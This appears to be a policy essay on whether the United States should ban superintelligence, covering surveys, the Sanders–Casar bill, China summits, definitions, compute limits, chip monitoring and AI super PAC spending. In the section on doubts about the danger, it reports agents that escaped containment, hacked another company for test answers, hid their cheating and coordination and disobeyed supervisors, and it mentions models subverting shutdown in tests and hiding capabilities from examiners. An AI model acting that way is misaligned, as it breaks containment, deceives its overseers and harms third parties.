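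Researchers seem to differ from the public more on how fast AI should progress. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart, Sandkühler and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. In late 2023, they asked what rate of progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose slower progress, 27% the current speed and 38% faster progress. That year, about half of American adults thought AI was developing too fast.

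Between 38% and 51% of the researchers, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Some of them must have seen a serious risk of catastrophe without wanting AI to slow down. They may have expected faster progress to help with safety, or thought the benefits were worth the risk.

Both surveys are now old as evidence of current views. In 2023, Amodei thought a pause made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones, but he has since changed his position on slowing down. Other researchers may also have changed theirs as AI began to automate their work. The July statement is some evidence of this, but its signers were self-selected, and it did not record how many people declined to sign.

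### Do the companies' proposals narrow the gap with the public?

More Americans want AI companies to slow down than to stop, and Amodei, Altman, Musk and Hassabis now publicly support slowing down. They are also closer to the public than the White House is on government review, since most voters prefer mandatory review to voluntary review.

Anthropic's specific commitments are less impressive. On 30 November it announced that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model for research on improving future ones. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days (Parekh, 2026, in *AI*). Anthropic also delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, for its next system by at least six weeks. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading, which suggests investors did not see these measures as much of a sacrifice.

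In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds the 14-day wait so inadequate that the Grand Canyon comparison now seems too generous. Over six generations of models, a number he uses for illustration, the waits would total only 84 days. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and a first small step. A company that waits alone loses ground to its rivals, which is a reasonable argument for a law requiring every company to wait longer. But any fixed waiting period ends whether or not researchers have made the next model safe.

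The public sets a stricter condition. A large majority of likely voters want companies to show they can control systems smarter than humans before building them. Altman told the Security Council that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone, and Amodei has written that society must have a say. Neither has proposed a procedure for the public to refuse superintelligence altogether.

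Critics suspect that the companies want to replace a ban with something weaker. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown whose terms it dislikes, and names Sanders' proposal as the more extreme alternative. Karpf (2026) observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei's essay appeared nine days after Sanders and Casar announced their bill.

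Although the timing is suggestive, Amodei had asked for government power to block models in June and signed the employees' statement in July, before either sponsor announced a ban. Asking for regulation has also won Anthropic little support. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that his proposals have met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

Whatever the motive, a weaker law could take the place of a ban by satisfying the many voters who choose a ban only when the alternative is no regulation, or by overriding stricter state laws, as part of Anthropic's October draft would have done. But it could also make a later ban easier to enforce, because inspectors with the same access to a laboratory as its employees would be well placed to notice if the laboratory started building a superintelligence.

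## What reasons do officials give for refusing a ban, and how strong are they?

Officials and outside critics give five main reasons for refusing to ban superintelligence: China would pull ahead, the country would lose the technology's benefits, nobody can define superintelligence, nobody could enforce a ban, and the danger may not be real. The China argument is strong against a ban by the United States alone, and the definition argument is strong against the Sanders–Casar bill as written, but neither rules out a carefully drafted treaty. Enforcement is the hardest problem for any ban, because powerful AI will probably become cheaper to build and easier to hide.

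### Competition with China

Trump describes AI as a race in which the United States is leading China "by a lot", Roll Call reports. Daniel Castro, who heads the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, gave a fuller version of the argument on the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill. "China will not stop developing advanced AI simply because the United States does," he said in a statement (ITIF, 2026). By this argument, an American ban would give China a decisive lead and do nothing to remove the underlying risks.

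Part of the argument about racing China assumes that whoever builds superintelligence first will be able to control it. If nobody can, as the campaigners believe, the winner gains nothing, and an American superintelligence would endanger Americans as much as a Chinese one. But the other part of the argument holds even if the campaigners are right, because if China continued after the United States stopped, someone would still build the dangerous system, only later.

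The length of the delay depends partly on the size of the American lead. If the United States really is far ahead, it could halt for about as long as that lead before China caught up, and perhaps longer, since Chinese companies would no longer have new American models to learn from. Trump's boast therefore makes a temporary halt look less damaging to the United States, but it does not support a permanent ban by one country, because such a ban would outlast any lead.

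The sponsors reply that other countries can agree to stop too. In Grabien's *We Should Treat AI as We Treat Biochemical and Nuclear Weapons*, Casar said that during the Cold War the United States forbade private groups to develop nuclear weapons and negotiated with allies and adversaries to stop their spread. Sanders told Cappelletti that Ronald Reagan had worked out a nuclear treaty with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, and that the United States could do something similar now. The bill would also use export controls to keep the technology for superintelligence from leaving the country.

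The nuclear comparison supports a treaty better than it supports the bill. Reagan and Gorbachev agreed in 1987 to destroy a class of missiles that both countries already had, and each side could inspect the other. The United States negotiated before it disarmed, whereas the bill's pause on advanced AI would start without any agreement. American law also stopped only companies and individuals from building nuclear weapons, not the government, which is much easier for a government to accept.

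#### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, have held two summits since Sanders and Casar announced the bill. The first, in Washington, ended on 26 September with an agreement to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating. The White House also said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence".

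They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence with great interest but had not gone into a specific definition. Without one, both governments could use "superintelligence" to mean AI in general, and their negotiators would then need another word for what campaigners want to prohibit.

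Trump and Xi disagreed about regulation. Trump warned that it could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

The most specific result concerned weapons. On 20 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", using the administration's abbreviation for AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how the agreement would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

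Even a detailed version of the agreement would be very different from a ban, because it would limit which decisions armed forces leave to AI but not how capable either country could make AI. Bessent said that the two countries' competition for AI supremacy would not affect the agreement. In the same week, the Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese organizations can rent in foreign data centers.

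The summits weaken the claim that China would refuse to discuss any limits. Xi has publicly asked for human control, and both governments now have officials assigned to discuss AI incidents. However, a country that is behind has an obvious reason to favor rules that slow the leader, so Xi's position is weak evidence of what China would do if it were ahead. Sanders had urged Trump to seek a ban on superintelligence from Xi, but none of the announced results concerned a ban. The leaders were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

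#### A ban that waits for China

Congress could avoid most of the competition objection by passing a ban that took effect only once China had adopted an equivalent one and admitted inspectors. Hassabis and Amodei have said they would accept a pause or a slowdown if other countries joined. Such a law would never put the United States behind, but development would continue during the negotiations, which could take longer than building a superintelligence.

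An immediate pause would avoid this delay and might show China that the United States was serious. But it could also remove China's main reason to sign, since China would already have the American restraint it wanted. There is no good evidence about which effect would be larger.

The objection that a ban would give China the lead in AI is much weaker in Britain, which can't claim to hold that lead. A British ban could still drive away investment and researchers, because Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, could move the restricted work elsewhere.

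### Growth, medicine and military strength

Castro also called the bill "a profound mistake" because more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs, advance science, raise productivity and lower costs for American families. The administration makes a similar case against regulation in general. Sanders thinks Trump is "mainly concerned about the economic implications of a slowdown".

Most of these benefits do not obviously require superintelligence. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has helped biologists worldwide, though it can do little besides predict the shapes of proteins. Its training took a tiny fraction of the 10^25 operations at which the Sanders–Casar pause begins. Existing general models could also keep spreading through hospitals, offices and laboratories for years under a ban on superintelligence alone.

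The objection is stronger against other parts of the bill. ITIF criticized a "sweeping ban on future advances", which overstates a ban on superintelligence but fairly describes a pause on every large new model. The Sanders and Casar summary published that day also defined superintelligence as AI that could match human performance, and such AI might do a lot of useful work. Critics made a similar complaint about Sanders's earlier proposal for a moratorium on new AI data centers. IBTimes UK's *Bernie Sanders, AOC Push for Pausing Data Centres to Regulate AI Progress* (2026) reports that some Republicans and industry allies thought it bordered on "economic self-sabotage". A moratorium on construction would limit the computing power available for every use of AI, so its economic cost would come sooner and be easier to predict.

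Even a narrow ban would give up some benefits. Narrow AI is best at problems that scientists have already defined, and a system far better than any human at every kind of research might cure diseases that narrower tools never would. Whether to delay those cures depends on how much danger the delay would remove.

Suppose, as a rough illustration, that building superintelligence now carries a 10% risk of killing everyone, and that ten more years of safety research would halve it. The delay would save about 400 million lives on average, or 5% of the world's population. About 600 million people will die during those ten years, so the delay would save more lives than it lost unless a safe superintelligence could quickly prevent well over half of all deaths. The delay would be much harder to justify if the initial risk were 1%, and much easier if future generations were also counted.

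This reasoning supports a delay only until researchers know how to build superintelligence safely, because delaying longer would cause deaths and prevent none. It therefore favors the conditional ban in the 2025 Statement over the permanent one in the Sanders–Casar bill.

On military strength, Bessent argued that American laboratories had to keep their technological lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using. This is a good reason to keep improving defensive software, but not a strong reason to build superintelligence, which would help the armed forces only if they could control it. The argument does count against the bill's pause on all advanced AI, which could leave American defenders with older models while attackers elsewhere got better ones.

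### Defining superintelligence

In January 2026 the British government said that the definition of superintelligence was a matter of debate. This concern has some basis, because the sponsors of the Sanders–Casar bill have described what they want to ban in several ways, and each wording would cover different systems.

#### "Match or exceed human cognitive performance"

The summary by Sanders and Casar covered any system that matched or surpassed people at a broad range of tasks. Whether the leading models of late 2026 qualify depends on which people they have to match.

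- **An average adult:** the models almost certainly qualify. They write, translate, program and solve mathematical problems better than most people can.
- **A trained professional:** they qualify in some fields, above all programming and mathematics, but are less dependable on long, loosely defined projects. The answer then depends on how many fields make up "a broad range".
- **The best person in each field:** they do not qualify overall, although they surpass nearly everyone at some tasks.

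The summary also covered a system that someone could "easily" modify to reach the threshold. A model that was below the threshold on its own might reach it once a developer gave it better tools or let several copies work together. A company could therefore release a legal product that became illegal a month later because a customer had improved it.

The bill as introduced defines a superintelligence as a system that beats humans in most domains or tasks, Stan reports. That probably excludes today's models if the comparison is with experts, but "most" creates a new difficulty because somebody has to decide which tasks to count. Suppose a regulator divides mental work into 100 tasks, and a system is superhuman at 40 of them, including hacking, persuasion and biology. The system would not qualify as a superintelligence, though it could be extremely dangerous.

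The bill's other test, the ability to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, is meant to catch such a system. It describes the danger better than any comparison with human performance does. But regulators could not test for this ability directly, because only a successful attempt would prove it conclusively. They would have to infer it from smaller exercises, and a system that could deceive people might hide it.

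#### Lists of dangerous capabilities

The bill also lists six "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Early accounts differed on whether these were grounds for a ban or only warning signs. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article by Del Schlangen in the libertarian magazine Reason, quotes the text and reports that it would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of these traits. The criminal penalties would apply to reckless as well as deliberate violations.

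The first trait on the list is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Schlangen points out that the sponsors' press release describes today's models as able to automate research to build smarter AI, and to get around restrictions to hack into computers, another listed trait. By the sponsors' account, then, their bill would outlaw systems that companies already sell.

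A court would not be bound by a press release, and might read "automate" to mean doing the whole job without people. But the other traits have the same problem. Common Dreams reports that the bill would prohibit programs able to subvert shutdown commands, which existing models have already done in tests. A supporter could answer that a cautious country should forbid exactly these abilities. In that case the bill would ban much of today's most capable AI, and its sponsors should defend that ban instead of presenting the bill mainly as a ban on something nobody has built.

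Casar has since suggested a narrower law. In November he posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement) and told an interviewer that a "skinny bill" on this alone might attract Republicans. Such a bill would prohibit an activity, so nobody would have to measure a system against human intelligence, but the activity would still need a definition. When the interviewer asked how such a ban would work, Casar pointed to the larger bill, which uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it. Programmers at AI companies use AI to write code every day, and a law would have to distinguish that from a system that runs research by itself.

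#### Limits on computing power

Lawmakers can count the operations needed to train a system instead of judging its intelligence. A developer knows this number in advance, so a regulator can use it before the system exists, whereas a test of abilities requires a finished system.

The disadvantage of a compute threshold is that it measures how much computation went into training a model rather than how dangerous the model is. The Sanders–Casar pause would begin at 10^25 operations, while the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would apply to systems above 10^26, according to the bill tracker CongressDocket. The pause would halt a model that took 5 × 10^25 operations to train and the Act would not cover it, though its abilities would be the same under either bill.

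Both limits also fail to cover what happens after training. A developer can improve a model by giving it more time to reason, or by training a small model to imitate a large one. More than 1,000 OpenAI agents took part in the July 2026 break-out, and under a limit on training, their shared model would have counted only once.

| Threshold | Where it appears | Existing systems it could catch | Dangerous systems it could miss |
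|---|---|---|---|
| Matches or exceeds humans across "a broad range" of tasks | Summary of the Sanders–Casar bill | General-purpose chatbots | Systems superhuman at a few dangerous tasks |
| Beats humans in most domains or tasks | Sanders–Casar bill as introduced | Probably none, if the comparison is with experts | Systems superhuman at a few dangerous tasks |
| Shows any one precursor trait | Sanders–Casar bill as introduced | Models that help with AI research or can hack | Systems that hide the trait from examiners |
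| 10^25 training operations | Sanders–Casar pause | Large models with no dangerous skills | Smaller models with better algorithms |
| 10^26 training operations | Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Only the largest models | Any dangerous model below the limit |

A sensible law would combine these tests. A regulator could use computing power to choose which projects to examine, and the systems' abilities to decide which ones to forbid. The Risk Evaluation Act lets the energy secretary propose a new definition of advanced AI for Congress to approve, so the threshold can change as the technology does.

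Legislatures regularly pass laws with vague words such as "reckless" and "unfair", and leave regulators and courts to settle their meaning. The definition objection is therefore a reason to write a ban carefully rather than to reject one. But a law that can send people to prison for 20 years has to define fairly precisely what is forbidden, and the current bill does not.

### Monitoring chips and data centers

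A ban needs a way to find people who break it. Most proposals focus on hardware, because training a leading model requires thousands of specialized chips and only a few companies can make the best ones. Brendan Steinhauser, the safety advocate who declined to endorse the Sanders–Casar bill, has called for an "enforceable, verifiable" deal with China. A Clearer Thinking podcast episode featuring Malo Bourgon, who runs MIRI, covers chip tracking, training thresholds, inspections and an agreement between the United States and China as possible ways to "buy time".

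A monitoring system could work in four steps:

1. **Register the chips.** Manufacturers report every sale of an advanced chip, and owners report resales, so that a regulator knows who has large numbers of them.
2. **Check where they are.** Inspectors count chips on site, or the chips themselves exchange signals with trusted computers, whose response times reveal roughly how far away each chip is.
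3. **Find the data centers.** Large facilities use so much electricity and cooling that power companies and satellites can identify them.
4. **Check what they are doing.** Operators keep records of large computing jobs, and inspectors compare them with the facility's power use to look for a forbidden training run.

The last step is the most intrusive and the most necessary. The same chips can train a superintelligence or answer customers' questions, so knowing where they are does not reveal what they are used for. It also does not reveal who is using them. The Commerce Department's November restrictions had to cover foreign data centers because Chinese organizations could rent chips there without importing any.

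#### How small a site could hide a large run

Sanders' proposed data center moratorium shows what a physical threshold might look like. According to the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), it covers facilities that develop or operate AI models "at scale", or that draw more than 20 megawatts at peak and use either high-performance server racks or liquid cooling.

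The length of a training run is the number of operations divided by the combined speed of the chips. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second during training and needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment. A 20-megawatt site could run about 14,000 of them and would reach 10^25 operations in three weeks. A site one-tenth that size would need about seven months and would fall below the power limit. Newer chips do more work for the same electricity, so both sites would now finish sooner.

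Inspectors could easily find a run far above 10^25 operations, but a patient violator could hide one near that level, especially by splitting it among several small sites. The phrase "at scale" might legally cover those sites, but it would not make them easier to find.

#### Why enforcement gets harder

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. If the number required fell by half every year, a system that needs 10^26 operations today would need fewer than 10^25 in a little over three years, or in about two years if the number fell by two-thirds annually. A regulator could keep lowering the limit on operations, but would gradually have to monitor universities, hospitals and ordinary businesses, and eventually perhaps home computers.

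AI may speed up the decline in cost. Barrett (2026) reports in *AI is now building its own successor* that, in one week of September 2026, leading laboratories made two separate disclosures that AI was increasingly building its own next version. Banning automated AI research could slow that decline, which is one of the better arguments for Casar's skinny bill. But research on algorithms leaves fewer physical traces than a large data center, so enforcing the ban would depend on inspectors inside the laboratories and on employees willing to report violations.

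International enforcement is harder still. China is building its own chips, which an American registry of sales would not cover. Bessent thinks Chinese producers are "probably many years behind", which suggests outside controls on hardware could work for some time but not indefinitely. After that, a ban would require China's consent and inspectors in Chinese data centers. China would presumably demand the same access to American ones, and Trump has rejected international control of AI.

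A ban that stopped every large company would probably delay superintelligence considerably, even if some people still managed to break it. Most prohibitions can tolerate a few violations. But if campaigners are right that a single superintelligence could destroy humanity, this ban has to work every time, while the number of people able to break it keeps growing. A ban is therefore more convincing as a way to gain years for safety research than as a permanent solution.

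### Doubt that the danger is real

Castro accepted that advanced AI raised real questions but said that "many of the most dire risks remain speculative", while the technology's benefits were already tangible. The British government has said only that people disagree about whether anyone could achieve superintelligence.

Events in 2026 have made it harder to dismiss loss of control as only a theory. Axios reports that the July incident began as a safety exercise, in which OpenAI's agents escaped containment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment. The agents tried to hide their cheating and coordination, and acknowledged to one another that they were disobeying their human supervisors. Sanders and Casar had good reason to cite the incident, because it combined deception and coordination with a real attack on another company.

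The incident falls well short of proving that superintelligence would kill everyone. The agents were trying to complete a task, not to take power, and people discovered what they had done. A skeptic could call it a serious engineering failure that better training and security would fix. The disagreement is now mostly about whether safety methods will improve as fast as AI does. The warning from the heads of Britain's AI Security Institute makes it hard to be as confident as the skeptic.

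The case for doubting that superintelligence is near has also weakened. In November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate it had measured between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Reason, METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. The estimate makes a plan that assumes decades of warning look risky, though it doesn't show when superintelligence will arrive, because faster progress on well-specified tasks may not carry over to every kind of work.

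Some organizations now accept the danger without supporting a ban. The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* (2026) describes the potential threat from automated AI research as "time-sensitive enough for Congress to act decisively", and proposes a joint select committee of the two houses. An official can take the warnings seriously and still prefer a milder response, so disbelief alone no longer explains much of the opposition.

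#### Present harms

Other officials would rather deal with harms that are already happening. Fraud, cyberattacks and job losses have identifiable victims, and governments can see whether a remedy works. British ministers tended toward this view when they rejected Sobel's bill and considered narrower measures instead.

A government can address both present harms and the risks of superintelligence, and some measures serve both purposes. A requirement to report incidents would help police investigate cyberattacks now and might later reveal a system escaping control. Sanders has campaigned on jobs and electricity prices as well as on extinction. Present harms are a reason for a legislature not to spend all its time on superintelligence, but they have little bearing on whether to prohibit it, since a remedy for fraud would not make a superintelligence safe.

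The doubts about superintelligence are also hard to reconcile with the other objections. If superintelligence is impossible or very distant, banning it would sacrifice almost nothing, and the complaints about lost cures and a Chinese victory would apply only to the pause and the other restrictions on existing AI. If it is close enough to decide the competition with China, it needs rules now. Castro can consistently believe that AI will be powerful and that people will control it, but the second belief needs evidence, and the incidents of 2026 are evidence against it.

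### Which objections apply to any ban

A conditional ban by treaty would avoid many of these objections. It would take effect in the United States and China together, exempt narrow AI, use computing power to select projects for inspection, and end once researchers could show that superintelligence was safe. The competition argument would then apply only if China cheated, and the definition argument would apply only to borderline systems. Most of the economic argument would disappear because companies could keep selling and improving AI below the threshold.

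Two objections would remain. A ban postpones whatever benefits only superintelligence could bring, which is justified only if the danger is substantial. It also becomes harder to enforce as algorithms improve, especially if it is permanent like the one in the Sanders–Casar bill, which would have to hold long after powerful AI had become cheap.

Officials who object to a ban only because they fear losing the race with China should be willing to consider a treaty with China. But Trump opposes both stopping alone and international control, so such a treaty would resolve his first objection but raise the second.

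## Why has majority support not moved legislators further?

Majority support has not moved legislators further mainly because very few Americans choose candidates based on AI. A legislator who ignores the majority therefore loses little, while one who backs a ban can expect opposition from a rich industry and no comparable help from the groups that favor regulation. Most voters also prefer mandatory standards to a ban, so legislators who refuse a ban are partly following public opinion. That preference does not explain why Congress has not passed mandatory standards.

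### How AI ranks among voters' concerns

Political scientists define "salience" as how much an issue matters to voters compared with other issues, especially when they vote. AI has become more salient, but from a very low level. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a survey in which the Democratic firm Blue Rose Research asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues. AI had risen in importance more than any other issue but ranked only 29th.

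In a September 2026 poll of 1,502 registered voters, AI ranked last among 13 issues, though half of them said it was moving too fast (Gold, 2026, *The public wants a say in AI development*). A new organization launched by Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had run for Congress on AI safety, sponsored the poll and had good reason to want AI to rank higher.

AI remained a low priority for voters in the November midterms. PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters' top issues* (2026) reports that about four in ten voters called the economy the country's most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy, leaving about three in ten for all other issues. These figures are from the AP Voter Poll, which surveyed about 80,000 voters in all 50 states (PBS News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026)). Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican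 polling firm Cygnal, said AI ranked last in its post-election polling, at "one percent of what drove their vote" (Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

If 1% of voters switched from one candidate to the other, the margin would change by two points. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) gives results for five competitive races in which AI groups had a favored candidate, with margins of about 3 to 7 points. On Buchanan's figure, the voters who cared most about AI could not have decided any of these races, even if they had all changed sides together.

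Cygnal's figure is compatible with the exit polls in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), which found that data centers were a major factor for over half of voters. A voter can call several things major factors, but Cygnal's figure seems to measure what mattered most. Opposition to data centers also has a lot to do with electricity bills and water, so little can be inferred from the exit polls about how many people voted with superintelligence in mind.

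Low salience matters much less when voters can decide an issue separately. On the same day, voters in 41 local contests decided measures on data centers, and the side opposing development won 40. Those voters did not have to weigh data centers against inflation or health care. Voters are unlikely to decide on a superintelligence ban separately, because the United States has no national referendum, and a candidate for Congress who supports a ban also has positions on taxes, abortion and immigration.

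Legislators in the most competitive seats face the same public opinion as other legislators. In January and February 2026, the AI Policy Institute surveyed likely voters in ten toss-up House districts and eight states with competitive Senate races. Its report, *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails*, found that 81% in each group preferred regulatory guardrails, while 8% in the districts and 6% in the states preferred no regulation. A senator from one of those states could accept these findings and still expect to lose almost no votes by doing nothing.

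In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended in early October, 57% of registered voters thought the Trump administration was not taking the risks of AI seriously enough, and 54% thought the same of Congress, according to Yam News (2026). Even among Republicans, a third criticized the administration. In May, CBS News found that two-thirds of adults doubted government policy would ensure that AI was used appropriately. Such dissatisfaction puts pressure on politicians only if it affects how people vote, and most people put other issues first.

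### Campaign money for and against regulation

The companies and investors with the most at stake consider AI important. Much of their election money goes through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates.

The largest pro-industry network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with $100 million and planned to support friendly politicians and oppose those it saw as holding the industry back (Fortune (2025)). It wants light regulation and a national standard that would override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. By April 2026, the network and its affiliates said they had raised more than $140 million (Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026)).

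A rival network, Public First, campaigns for stronger safeguards. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave it $1 million. Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit associated with the network, on the condition that none of it went to elections. Both networks have separate arms for Democrats and Republicans.

AI super PACs favoring safety rules and those backing the industry together spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 cycle. Rogelberg reports that by late June the groups favoring safety rules had spent more, nearly $28 million compared with $22 million for pro-industry groups.

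#### Alex Bores's campaign in New York

More than a quarter of that $79 million went into the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th District, in Manhattan. Bores had co-written the RAISE Act, the state's law on advanced AI. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him, and groups favoring safety rules spent about $19 million to support him, most of it from Public First. Micah Lasher won with 39% of the vote, and Bores came second.

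Leading the Future therefore kept its best-known target out of Congress but gained little. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centers, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). In his victory speech, he said he would not take his cues from either AI company.

It is unclear whether the spending caused Bores to lose. Lasher was the favorite and had $10 million in support from former mayor Michael Bloomberg. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, said Bores was polling in single digits before the attacks began and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. But Bores also had about $19 million in outside support, which could explain his rise just as well.

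#### The November races

Both networks spent much less in the general election. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general election races. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats, and finished the cycle with just over $20 million in the bank.

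The table gives the results of the competitive races for which Sataua lists both the spending and the outcome.

| Race | Who spent money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | American Mission (Leading the Future) and a pro-data center group: $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
| Nebraska, Senate | Defending Our Values (Public First): about $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts won, 50.3% to 43.7% |
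| Florida, 25th House district | Think Big (Leading the Future): about $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D). Defending Our Values: about $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won, 51.5% to 46.4% |
| Montana, 1st House district | American Mission: about $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | Flint conceded, trailing 45.7% to 51.5% |

Each network backed one winner in these four races. All three losing candidates were Republicans in a good year for Democrats, so the results are poor evidence of what voters thought about AI or the AI industry's money. South Carolina is a partial exception, because the winner, Annie Andrews, attacked her opponent over the industry's support, calling her "Data Center Darline".

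#### Money as a warning to other politicians

A super PAC can influence legislators without winning elections. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that the spending was partly about "sending a signal to other politicians". Leading the Future is signaling that the industry will target anyone who pushes for AI regulation without its input. Bores warned during his campaign that the attacks would deter other lawmakers (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*).

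The cryptocurrency industry developed this strategy. Its main super PAC, Fairshake, counts many easy victories to make itself look unbeatable. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, calculates that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. White thinks much of these groups' leverage in Congress comes from lawmakers' fear of their dominance, and that this fear should now be weaker.

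Campaign money can frighten politicians even when it goes unspent. According to *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026), AI-focused groups had raised $107 million by mid-August 2026 and spent $55.5 million of it on federal races. A House member considering an AI bill would have known that Leading the Future could afford another campaign like the one against Bores.

It is hard to measure how often legislators are deterred, because those who decide not to introduce a bill rarely say so. The visible evidence from 2026 suggests that deterrence was limited. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, won a June race for the state Senate after he defied White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill and publicly attacked AI super PAC money. Axios concluded that challenging the industry was not proving "politically toxic". Sam Altman of OpenAI said in October that AI money in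 politics was clearly not working.

AI companies and their executives also give directly to candidates. Citation Needed, White's newsletter, lists about $109,000 in donations to the Republican House speaker, Mike Johnson, and about $104,000 to the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries. These sums are tiny for party leaders and probably buy access more than votes. Ro Khanna, who called for inspections and safety standards in September, received about $97,000.

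Campaign money is a bigger obstacle to a ban than to safety standards. A legislator who proposes safety standards may draw attacks from Leading the Future but can hope for help from Public First. Neither network campaigns for a ban, and Amodei, one of Public First's donors, has called stopping AI development undesirable. A legislator who endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill could therefore face the same attacks without Public First's help.

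### What legislators think their constituents want

Some legislators may not know that most voters want restrictions on AI. Research on other issues has found that politicians often misjudge public opinion, usually in the same direction.

Broockman and Skovron (2018), in *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites*, surveyed 3,765 state-level politicians in 2012 and 2014, asking what share of people in their districts supported policies on nine issues in all. They compared the answers with estimates of actual district opinion based on large national surveys and data on who lived in each district. Politicians from both parties overestimated support for conservative policies, and Republicans overestimated it more. One likely reason was that conservative citizens contacted their legislators more often.

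*Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes 2019) found a similar problem among congressional staff. The 2016 survey asked 101 chiefs of staff and legislative directors, about one in ten of those invited, about five issues, including background checks for gun buyers and limits on carbon emissions. Staff misjudged what constituents wanted, and those who relied more on business and conservative groups for information were further off. Staff also tended to assume that constituents agreed with them. The sample was small, so the average errors are uncertain, and the offices that answered may not have been typical.

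No published study appears to have asked legislators or their staff to estimate public support for a ban on superintelligence, or for any other AI policy. If legislators still underestimate support for liberal positions, they underestimate support for regulating AI companies, since regulating business is usually a liberal position. AI lobbyists visiting congressional offices could make the error larger.

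There are also reasons to expect a smaller error on AI. By late 2026 legislators had dozens of public polls to consult, and advocacy groups were eager to show them the results. The local votes on data centers were even harder to miss. Andrew Mamo, a Democratic communications adviser quoted by Mills, said Governors Greg Abbott of Texas and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania became more skeptical of data centers as the election approached. Mamo attributed this to public resistance but had not seen the governors' private polling.

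Legislators could also overestimate support for prohibition. One who saw only the Data for Progress result, in which 68% supported the Sanders–Casar bill, might think most constituents were committed to prohibition, although only 21% of likely voters chose a ban over standards. A useful study would ask legislators to estimate both numbers, tell a randomly chosen group the true figures, and measure whether this changed which bills they supported. If it did not, ignorance of public opinion would be a poor explanation for their inaction.

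### Whose opinion shapes policy

Legislators who know what the public wants may still respond more to someone else. Gilens and Page (2014) made the best-known case for this in *Testing Theories of American Politics*. They took 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 about proposed policy changes and checked whether the government adopted each change within four years. They then compared the preferences of middle-income Americans, Americans near the 90th income percentile, and organized interest groups. When they accounted for all three at once, high-income Americans and interest groups had substantial influence, while middle-income Americans had almost none.

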